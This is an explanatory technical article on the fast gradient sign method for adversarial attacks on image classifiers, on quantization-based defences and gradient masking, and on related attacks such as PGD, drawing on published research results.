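# The fast gradient sign method and quantization-based defences against it

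## Adversarial inputs, quantization and masked gradients

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple attack on neural networks. FGSM changes every value of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, by the same small amount, moving each value up or down to increase the network's error. Quantization stores a network's numbers in few bits so that the network uses less memory and runs faster on phones, cameras and other small devices. Several research groups have claimed that it also protects a network against FGSM and stronger related attacks. To judge such a claim, we need to know whether the defence removes the inputs that fool the network or leaves them in place and only disrupts the calculation that would find them.

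That calculation uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss measures how wrong a network's answer is, and the gradient gives, for each input value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. An attacker who has the gradient knows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss.

### Adversarial inputs and the limit epsilon

An adversarial input is an ordinary input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the more common name, "adversarial examples". They took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly and made changes that are hard to see, until the network labelled each one an ostrich. Random noise is far less effective. When noise made handwritten digits almost unreadable to a person, a network still classified about half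 of them correctly, but much smaller changes tailored to the network made it misclassify all of them.

A definition needs a measure of "slightly". FGSM uses the largest change to any single input value, which mathematicians call the max norm, and the limit on it is epsilon:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original input and $x'$ the altered one. Every pixel may change at once, but none by more than epsilon.

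Papers state epsilon on two scales. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many networks take values from 0 to 1, so dividing by 255 converts the first scale to the second. The common limit of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) uses 8, while *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses 0.031, also given as 8/256, for practically the same limit. Some networks rescale their inputs again. In the best-known illustration by Goodfellow and colleagues, the epsilon of .007 is one step of an 8-bit image after the network's own conversion, compared with about 0.004 on the plain 0 to 1 scale.

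The appropriate size for epsilon depends on the images. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to them. For the handwritten digits in MNIST they allowed 0.25, about 64 on the 0 to 255 scale, because nearly all of those pixels are either ink or blank and people can still read the altered digits easily. The same epsilon would be a very large change to a photograph.

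Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a particular attack at a particular epsilon. A better attack can only lower it, so a high figure may mean a robust model or a poor attack. An attack that exceeds epsilon by mistake can make the figure too low. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, had to correct their first results because a bug had let the perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size.

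### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker a defence is meant to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker who may replace the whole picture always succeeds. With FGSM, the attacker can change each input value by at most epsilon and usually aims for any wrong label, which leaves the attacker's knowledge to be specified.

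In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and knows how the defence works. If the defence uses random numbers, Athalye and colleagues assume the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or has no access to the model at all.

A transfer attack is a black-box attack that uses the gradient of another model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that the attacker needs only the labels the target returns. They sent a small set of images to the target and trained a substitute network on the labels it returned. They then used the substitute's gradients to generate new images in directions where its output was changing, and had the target label those as well. After a few rounds, the substitute had roughly the same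 boundaries between classes as the target. The researchers generated adversarial images against the substitute, whose weights they knew, and sent them to the target. A digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these images.

Transfer attacks work because different networks often make the same mistakes, as Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed. The transfer rate varies a good deal. When they made the smallest changes that fooled one small digit-recognition network, only 6.6% of the altered inputs also fooled a slightly larger network of the same type, while 20.3% transferred in the opposite direction. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that the target is robust, even though a successful one proves that those inputs fool it.

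### What quantization does to a number

Networks commonly train with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, put the saving from a move to 8 bits at a factor of 4 in memory and 16 in the cost of matrix multiplication. The most common scheme, uniform quantization, spaces the permitted values evenly. It has a step size $s$, a number of bits $b$ and a whole-number offset $z$, which ensures that zero has an exact representation:

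$$x_{\text{int}} = \text{clamp}\left(\text{round}(x/s) + z;\ 0,\ 2^b - 1\right), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,(x_{\text{int}} - z)$$

The clamp sets values below 0 to 0 and values above $2^b - 1$ to $2^b - 1$. The device stores the integer $x_{\text{int}}$, which represents the value $\hat{x}$.

With 2 bits, a step of 1/3 and no offset, a quantizer can output only 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Dividing an input of 0.45 by the step gives 1.35, which rounds to the integer 1 and produces an output of 1/3. The rounding error is about 0.117, and for inputs within the range it never exceeds half a step. An input of 1.4 would round to 4, but the largest integer is 3, so the output is 1, with a clipping error of 0.4. A larger step covers a wider range of inputs but rounds them more coarsely.

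Suppose an attacker adds 0.031 to each pixel value before it is rounded to 2 bits. An input of 0.45 becomes 0.481, which still rounds to 0.333, so rounding removes the change. But 0.48 becomes 0.511, which moves its rounded value from 0.333 to 0.667, more than ten times the change the attacker made. If pixel values are spread evenly, about one in eleven will jump like this, and the average change across the image stays at about 0.031. People who expect coarse rounding to filter out small perturbations are considering only the pixels that do not jump. With 8 bits the step is 1/255, so the same attack moves 0.45 by eight steps and rounding filters out almost nothing.

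Papers use the word "quantization" for rounding in different places, and the place matters for an attack.

- Rounding the input reduces the colour depth of the image before it enters the network. The network itself can stay at full precision.
- Rounding the weights changes the stored parameters. For any given model they are then constants, so the loss still has an ordinary gradient with respect to the input.
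- Rounding the activations, the intermediate values that each layer passes to the next, inserts a rounding step between the input and the loss. Lin and colleagues consider this the kind most closely related to adversarial inputs, because the perturbation travels through it.
- Rounding everything combines these effects. Binarized networks are an extreme case, with weights and often activations limited to -1 and +1.

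A result about networks with rounded weights thus cannot support a claim about rounded activations without a further test.

Methods also differ in when they introduce rounding. Post-training quantization rounds a trained network, sometimes using a few hundred unlabelled images to choose the step sizes. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adjust to it. Post-training quantization usually suffices at 8 bits, but may not with fewer. When Nagel and colleagues cut both the weights and the activations of ResNet18, an image classifier, to 4 bits, its accuracy on ImageNet photographs was 9.62% before retraining and 68.41% after, compared with 69.68% at full precision.

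### The zero derivative and the straight-through estimator

The derivative of the quantization function is zero almost everywhere, which is a difficulty for both quantization-aware training and an attacker. In the 2-bit example, every input between 1/6 and 1/2 produces the output 1/3, so the derivative is zero throughout that interval. At exactly 1/2 the output jumps and there is no derivative. The graph is a staircase, flat everywhere except at the edges of its steps, which is what "almost everywhere" means here.

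Backpropagation computes gradients in a neural network by multiplying the derivatives of successive operations along each path from the loss back to the input, so one zero factor makes the whole product zero. Rounding has a derivative of zero between its thresholds. If every path passes through a rounding step, the computed gradient is zero for every pixel, and FGSM has no direction in which to move. A finite change to the input can still push an activation across a rounding threshold, but the zero derivative does not reflect this.

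Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, examined several ways to train networks containing hard yes-or-no decisions. One of them, the straight-through estimator, uses the rounded value in the forward calculation, but in the backward calculation it treats the rounding step as if it had passed its input through unchanged, so the step's derivative counts as 1. If the loss rises at a rate of 2 with respect to the rounded value, the true gradient with respect to the unrounded value is 2 × 0 = 0, while the straight-through gradient is 2 × 1 = 2.

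For uniform quantization the rule is usually

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial x} \approx \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ lies within the clipping range} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

which Nagel and colleagues give and which *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) still uses. The 1 is false at any single point, but it is the average slope of the staircase: between 0 and 1 the input rises by 1 and so does the output. Outside the range the output stays at its limit however far the input moves, so the zero there is correct.

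The trick takes one line of code. Lin and colleagues write the quantized value as $x + \text{stop\_gradient}[\text{Quantize}(x) - x]$, where the stop-gradient function makes the software treat the bracket as a constant. The two $x$ terms cancel in the forward calculation, leaving the rounded value, and only the first $x$ contributes to the gradient in the backward calculation. An attacker can use the same substitution on a finished model. Athalye and colleagues used it against defences that pass the input through a non-differentiable step, and later generalised it to steps that do not resemble the identity.

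### Masked gradients

Papernot and colleagues gave the name gradient masking to defences that leave a model without useful gradients although adversarial inputs still exist nearby. A masked gradient need not be zero, since Zhang and colleagues count a gradient as masked whenever its direction is not usefully aligned with the direction of the nearest adversarial inputs. Masking can also be unintentional. Athalye and colleagues divided the masking caused by a defence's design into three forms, and quantization can produce all three.

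Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because an operation is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Rounding activations causes this when the gradient is computed with the rounding function's true derivative. Stochastic gradients come from randomness when the model runs. A network that randomly rounds its values up or down gives a different gradient on every run, and the gradient from a single run may point the wrong way. Lin and colleagues object on these grounds to an early claim that binarized networks are robust.

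Gradients can vanish or explode because backpropagation multiplies many factors together. Some quantizers approximate the staircase with tanh, an S-shaped function that is nearly flat at both ends. Its derivatives there are small, and multiplying many of them can make the gradient vanish. Lin and colleagues re-implemented one tanh-based defence and found severe gradient masking, which they attributed to the shape of tanh. Under black-box attack, the network was no more robust than a full-precision one.

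Full-precision networks can also mask their gradients, because 32-bit floating-point arithmetic still has limited precision. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes this in classifiers for voting data, which had become so confident, with outputs of exactly 1 and 0, that their computed gradients were zero.

An attacker facing a masked gradient can use another model's gradient instead. Papernot and colleagues tested this on two digit classifiers trained on FGSM inputs, one with an epsilon of 0.15 and the other with 0.3. They attacked both using FGSM with an epsilon of 0.3. The attack on the first classifier succeeded on 10.12% of inputs when it used the classifier's own gradients and on 38.54% when it used a substitute model's, so much of the apparent protection had come from an unhelpful gradient. On the second classifier the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%, so its protection, at least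 against this one-step attack, did not depend on which model's gradient the attacker used.

The gap can be much wider. Zhang and colleagues examined a defence that adds noise to an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Under a standard set of attacks at 8/255, it kept about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. To attack it, they replaced its rule for combining predictions with a plain average, averaged the gradients over many random draws, and tested the resulting inputs on the unmodified defence. With a few further adjustments to the attack, accuracy fell to 11%.

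Transfer attacks are especially easy against quantized models, because a full-precision version of the same network often exists and can serve as the substitute. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns of this route and adds that transfer attacks often succeed more against quantized targets than against full-precision ones. Neither that pattern nor gradient masking seems to be a general rule for quantized models. *AERIAL* (2026) tested 8-bit versions of EEGNet, a network that classifies recordings of brain activity, at an epsilon of 0.005. A direct attack on the version rounded after training left it with 22.57% accuracy, and inputs made on the full-precision network left it with 22.78%. The full-precision network kept 22.83% when attacked directly, so in this case 8-bit rounding neither hid the adversarial inputs from an attacker nor removed them.

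## How the fast gradient sign method works

FGSM makes an adversarial input from a single gradient. The earlier attack by Szegedy and colleagues solved an optimisation problem for every image, which made it too slow to use throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this optimisation with a formula, which they derived by treating the loss as linear in the input.

### Deriving the perturbation

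Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and let $\eta$ be the change the attacker adds to $x$. For a small change, the loss is close to its linear approximation:

$$J(\theta, x + \eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \eta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

The attacker cannot alter the first term, so the task is to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every $|\eta_i|$ at or below epsilon. Each input value has its own term in the sum, so the attacker can choose each change separately. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by epsilon. If $g_i$ is negative, the best choice is to lower it by epsilon. Either way the term contributes $\epsilon |g_i|$. Writing all the choices together gives the FGSM perturbation:

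$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by epsilon times the sum of the absolute gradient values. (The original paper describes the step as linearising around $\theta$, but the quantity that varies is $x$.)

The method uses the sign of the gradient because the threat model limits the perturbation's max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. An attacker who changes one pixel by epsilon can change all the others by epsilon without increasing this norm. If the limit were on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the best direction would be the gradient itself, with larger changes to the pixels that affect the loss most.

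The sign function also discards the size of each gradient value. A value of 0.000001 moves a pixel as far as a value of 10, so a defence that only shrinks the gradients does not stop FGSM. But FGSM fails when the gradient is exactly zero, which rounding activations can cause. The attack then returns the original image, so adversarial accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

### The algorithm and its targeted variant

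An attacker with the network's weights runs FGSM in five steps:

1. Run the network on the input and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Backpropagate the loss to the input, with the weights fixed, to get one gradient value per input value.
3. Replace each gradient value with its sign: +1, -1 or 0.
4. Multiply the signs by epsilon and add them to the input.
5. Clip the result to the valid range, such as 0 to 1.

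The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Clipping can make some changes smaller than epsilon. If a pixel has the value 0.97 and epsilon is 0.1, adding epsilon gives 1.07 and clipping brings it back to 1, so the pixel changes by only 0.03. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes CleverHans, a software library of attacks in which clipping is optional. The report's printed formula for FGSM omits the sign function, so taken literally, it would define a different attack, with changes proportional to the gradient.

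Saving the perturbed image as an ordinary image file rounds each value to one of 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report that this rarely affects the success of FGSM at an epsilon of 0.1, which is a change of more than 25 levels. Rounding matters more for their own attacks, which make much smaller changes.

In the targeted variant, the attacker chooses a label $t$ that the network should give. The attack computes the loss for $t$ instead of the correct label and moves the input so as to lower it:

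$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t))$$

Both variants move every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full epsilon, except where clipping reduces the change, even if half of epsilon would have fooled the network. They don't search for the smallest change that would work because, as Carlini and Wagner stress, the method was designed for speed.

### A worked example

A linear classifier for images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a logit $z$. A positive logit means class A and a negative one means class B, and the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the logit into the probability of class A. Suppose every weight is either +0.02 or -0.02, and an image of class A has a logit of 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.77.

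With an epsilon of 0.1, FGSM subtracts 0.1 from every pixel with a positive weight and adds 0.1 to every pixel with a negative weight. Each change lowers the logit by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. Over 784 pixels the total is 1.568, so the logit falls from 1.2 to -0.368. The probability of class A falls to 0.41, so the classifier now predicts B.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1. Most of the contributions cancel. The shift is zero on average, and its typical size (standard deviation) is $\sqrt{784} \times 0.002 = 0.056$. Random noise alters every pixel by as much as FGSM does, but it would need a shift 21 times its typical size to change the answer.

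With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, FGSM shifts the logit by $\epsilon m n$, while random signs shift it by roughly $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$ when the weights are of similar size. The FGSM shift is therefore about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large, or 28 times in this example. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values, the ratio is about 388.

The example leaves out clipping. In a real MNIST digit, nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1, and a pixel at 0 cannot go down. If clipping cancelled half of the changes, the logit would fall by only 0.784, to 0.416, and the classifier would still output A.

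### Exact for logistic regression, approximate for deep networks

The classifier in the example is a logistic regression model, for which no other perturbation within epsilon can do more damage than FGSM. This is true even though the loss is curved. With labels $y$ of +1 and -1, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)}\right)$$

where $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. The loss always rises as $y(w \cdot x + b)$ falls, and that quantity is exactly linear in the input. The perturbation that lowers it most therefore raises the loss most.

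In the worked example, the attack raises the loss from 0.263 to 0.894, while the linear approximation predicts a rise to only 0.626. The approximation underestimates the increase but gets the direction right, and FGSM uses only the direction.

The loss under the worst possible perturbation then has a simple form:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\epsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)}\right)$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The added term resembles L1 weight decay, a common training penalty on the total size of the weights. But weight decay always adds its full penalty to the loss, while this term is inside the exponential and loses its effect once the model classifies an example with a wide enough margin. Goodfellow and colleagues found that even a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer of an MNIST network was too strong and left the training error above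 5%, whereas training on FGSM inputs worked well with an epsilon of 0.25.

FGSM is not guaranteed to be optimal with more than two classes, even for a linear model, because the perturbation that most favours one wrong class may not favour another. In a deep network, the gradient also changes as the input changes. Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so the gradient jumps whenever a ReLU switches on or off.

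Suppose raising a particular pixel increases the loss at a rate of 5 for the first 0.02, after which a ReLU switches and the loss falls at a rate of 3. The gradient at the original image is 5, so with an epsilon of 0.1 FGSM raises the pixel by the full 0.1. The loss changes by 5 × 0.02 - 3 × 0.08 = -0.14, so the attack lowers the loss it was meant to raise. An attack that recomputes the gradient after small steps, as PGD does, can avoid this.

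### Results from 2014

In the best-known demonstration of FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.007 to change how GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier, labelled a single photograph from ImageNet. They measured error rates on smaller images. Several of their models are maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Dataset | Epsilon | Error on FGSM inputs | Average confidence |
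|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s | MNIST | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s. The maxout networks usually gave very high confidence to their wrong answers, so a user could not have spotted the attack by looking for low-confidence predictions. Averaging twelve networks gave little protection, with an error rate of 87.9% even when the attack used the gradient of just one of them.

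These figures are for undefended networks under large perturbations. The CIFAR-10 epsilon is on a different scale from the others because the researchers rescaled those images to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

### Training on FGSM inputs

Since FGSM costs so little, a network can face fresh adversarial inputs at every step of its training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a weighted average of the loss on the original input and the loss on its FGSM version:

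$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1 - \alpha) J\left(\theta,\ x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\ y\right)$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* sets $\alpha$ to 0.5, so that the losses on clean and adversarial inputs count equally, and tries no other value. Training recalculates the adversarial inputs as the network's weights change, so that they keep targeting the current network.

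On MNIST, with an epsilon of 0.25, adversarial training cut the maxout network's error on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also slightly reduced a first network's error on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. The larger network's error on ordinary digits averaged 0.782% over five runs, compared with 1.14% for a network of that size without adversarial training.

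Training with random noise instead did little to protect networks against FGSM. Networks trained with a random change of plus or minus epsilon at each pixel still had 86.2% error on FGSM inputs, and those trained with noise drawn uniformly between those two limits had 90.4%. Random changes mostly cancel, as the worked example shows, so few of the training inputs are difficult for the network.

Even after this improvement, the trained network was still 81.4% confident, on average, when FGSM fooled it. Its error rate was 19.6% on FGSM inputs made with the original network's gradient and 17.9% on those made with its own. The small gap may be a mild case of gradient masking. The sign function, like rounding, also has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent on the training objective doesn't account for how the attack will change when the weights change. Networks trained this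 way can also remain vulnerable to PGD.

### The argument that networks are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues offered FGSM as evidence for their theory that networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because they are too linear. Designers choose ReLUs and maxout units because nearly linear functions are easy to train. If a deep network behaves roughly like the classifier in the worked example, thousands of tiny changes to its input can add up to a large change in its output. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that highly non-linear networks leave small pockets of error scattered densely through the space of possible images, much as rational numbers lie among the real numbers.

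Several of their observations fit this theory. When they moved an image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and recorded the logits, each logit followed a few long straight segments, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of epsilon. If the errors lay in tiny pockets, the answers would have kept changing. Carlini and Wagner later found similar behaviour on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. Between an image and an adversarial version made by their own attack, the target class's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

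The theory also explains why adversarial inputs transfer. If different networks trained on the same data all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with adversarial inputs made on a maxout network. When a shallow softmax classifier also got one of these wrong, it gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to stored examples and is much less linear, matched the maxout network's label on 54.3% of its own mistakes. FGSM also fooled the RBF network less often on MNIST, with a 55.4% error rate, and the network's average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%.

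If networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, making them less linear should help. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, lists thermometer encoding among the defences that build on this theory. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of bits.

### Objections from linear classifiers

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument from dimension is based only on the perturbation's effect. Adding more pixels of the same kind increases both that effect and the original logit in the same proportion. If the image in the worked example had four times as many pixels, with similar values and weights and no constant term, the attack would shift the logit by 6.272, but the logit would start at 4.8 instead of 1.2, so the ratio of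 the shift to the original logit would be the same.

They checked this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger. Both are roughly 0.16 per pixel, so higher resolution had not made the classifier easier to fool.

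Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial inputs, even though thousands of pixels contribute to the classifier's output. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half from black to grey and then towards white, at which point a person would change their answer as well.

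Their alternative explanation is that the boundary between classes tilts until it passes close to the data. Training images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary tilted along a direction in which they hardly vary can still classify them all correctly, but a small change to an image in that direction moves that image across the boundary. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives a related condition for linear classifiers, in which adversarial inputs depend on the angle between the classifier's weights and those of the true rule.

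These objections show that linearity and a large number of input dimensions are not sufficient to cause adversarial inputs. The comparison with random noise still holds, because the directed perturbation changes the output about $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as random noise of the same size.

### Measuring linearity along the FGSM direction

The objections so far concern linear models. Whether deep networks are nearly linear around real images has to be measured. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed an exact algorithm for finding every point where these pieces meet along a line between two inputs. They applied it to lines from test images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified, and to lines of the same length in random directions.

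The line between an image and its adversarial version crossed many of the network's linear pieces, whereas it would have stayed within one if the network were strictly linear between the two. The FGSM lines also crossed more pieces than the random ones. In one comparison of normally trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM to random crossings was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the theory's basic assumption.

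They acknowledged that the theory does not need strict linearity, because a line can have hundreds of kinks and remain almost straight if each one is slight. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the pieces along the way, and found an average difference of more than 250%. This is stronger evidence against the theory than the number of pieces. It is still compatible with the nearly straight logits that Carlini and Wagner found, because a gradient in hundreds of dimensions can change greatly in directions other than the one in which the input moves. Such changes still matter to an attacker, because the best signs at the original image may no longer be the best ones further along.

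Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed how a ReLU network can have many kinks and still be nearly linear. Very close to an input, individual kinks matter, and far from it the function may be very complicated. At intermediate distances, the kinks largely average out and the gradient hardly changes. For a random two-layer network with $d$ inputs, they proved that one step along the gradient, only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the length of the input, usually reverses the sign of the output. They regard this as theoretical confirmation of the linear theory, but the result concerns untrained networks and a step along the gradient itself, not its sign. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves a similar near-linearity for a trained two-layer network, under specific assumptions about the data.

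In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) measured how the gradient of large trained networks changed within an epsilon of 8/255 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet. The gradient changed very little in random directions and more in its own direction, where small deviations accumulated. But in the cases they plotted, a linear approximation followed the logits closely all the way to the adversarial input. They used the same approximation to choose which wrong class to attack. Their attack was five times faster on ImageNet than AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and fooled the networks on slightly more images.

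Melamed and colleagues measured networks trained to resist attacks, so this does not overturn the result from Sotoudeh and Thakur. Sotoudeh and Thakur had already found that such networks cross up to five times fewer linear pieces than normal ones. That finding fits poorly with the original theory that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, because the more robust networks were also more linear.

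Other experiments partially support the theory. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that removing the ReLUs from the later layers of a substitute network makes its adversarial inputs transfer better, and calls the theory "partially verified". *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) concludes that linearity alone may not explain the loss of accuracy, and that linearity has a stronger effect when combined with the requirement that a classifier's probabilities add up to one.

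Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write that researchers have reached no consensus on why adversarial inputs exist, and they propose another explanation. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that the images it assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. By the same measure, real photographs of a class vary in about 10. A region with so many dimensions lies close to every image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, although this correlation does not establish the cause. Salvatore et al. also object that the linear theory does not easily explain why attacks with many steps do better than FGSM, since the first step on a linear function would already be the best possible.

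## Why a one-step attack is a baseline and what it misses

Researchers still run FGSM first, though it was never the strongest attack available, because it needs only one gradient per image and no new code. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) test their networks with 50 gradient steps from each of 10 starting points. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that takes five million gradients, while FGSM takes ten thousand. The standard attack libraries already include FGSM. Papernot and colleagues, for example, supply it in CleverHans alongside stronger iterative attacks.

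FGSM images also transfer well between networks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, made adversarial images on one copy of the image classifier Inception v3 and tried them on a second copy trained from a different random start. At an epsilon of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, 56% of the FGSM images that fooled the first copy also fooled the second. The rate was 46% for an attack that repeats FGSM in small steps, and 13% for an iterative attack aimed at the class the network considers least likely. The order was reversed on the first copy, where the error rate was 65% for FGSM, 78% for repeated FGSM and 100% for the least-likely-class attack. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the network they run on.

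The advantage nearly disappears if the attacker sends every image without first checking that it fools the first copy. In that case, the second copy misclassified 52% of the FGSM images and 51% of the repeated FGSM images. These networks date from 2016, and the rates may differ for newer ones.

An FGSM test can refute a claim of robustness but provides little support for one. As Athalye and colleagues put it, an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that none does. Suppose a paper claims 80% adversarial accuracy at 8/255 and FGSM reduces the network's accuracy to 30%. The claim is false, because FGSM has found inputs within that limit that fool the network. If accuracy stays at 80% under FGSM, a stronger attack could still reduce it to zero.

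Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of robust training in a form that makes this clear:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker tries to solve the inner problem, which is to find the permitted change $\delta$ with the highest loss. FGSM attempts this in one step. Any attempt can fall short of the maximum, and a single step can fall far short when the loss is curved.

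### R+FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD

Suppose the loss depends on one pixel. Within 0.01 of the original value, the loss rises at a rate of 1 as the pixel gets brighter. Outside that range, the loss stays level as the pixel gets brighter still, but climbs at a rate of 10 as it gets darker. With an epsilon of 0.1, FGSM uses the slope at the original value, so it brightens the pixel by 0.1 and raises the loss by 0.01. Darkening the pixel by 0.1 would have lowered the loss by 0.01 and then raised it by 0.9, a net increase of 0.89.

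The basic iterative method, which is the repeated FGSM in the transfer experiment above, recomputes the gradient after each small step:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{n+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_n + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clip keeps every pixel within epsilon of its original value. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step on the 0 to 255 scale and took 10 steps for an epsilon of 8. Small steps let the attack turn back after passing a peak, but they do not help in the example above, because the attack brightens the pixel only until it reaches the flat stretch, where the gradient is zero.

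Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, proposed R+FGSM, which takes a random step before it computes the gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha)\, \text{sign}(\nabla_{x'} J(x', y))$$

The first formula moves each pixel up or down by $\alpha$ at random, and the second spends the rest of epsilon on an FGSM step from there. The attack still needs only one gradient. With $\alpha$ set to half of epsilon, as Tramèr and colleagues set it, the pixel in the example starts 0.05 darker half of the time. The slope there points towards darker values, so the attack gains the full 0.89. (Lin and colleagues print the formula with the gradient taken at the original image, which would remove the benefit of the random step.)

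PGD combines a random start with many steps:

$$x^0 = x + u, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Each entry of $u$ is a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest permitted input. Under the max norm, $\Pi$ is the same clipping as before, so PGD is the basic iterative method with a random start. A tester can run it from several starts and keep the most damaging result. In the example, a start succeeds if it is more than 0.01 darker than the original, which happens 45% of the time. If the tester uses ten starts, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 400.

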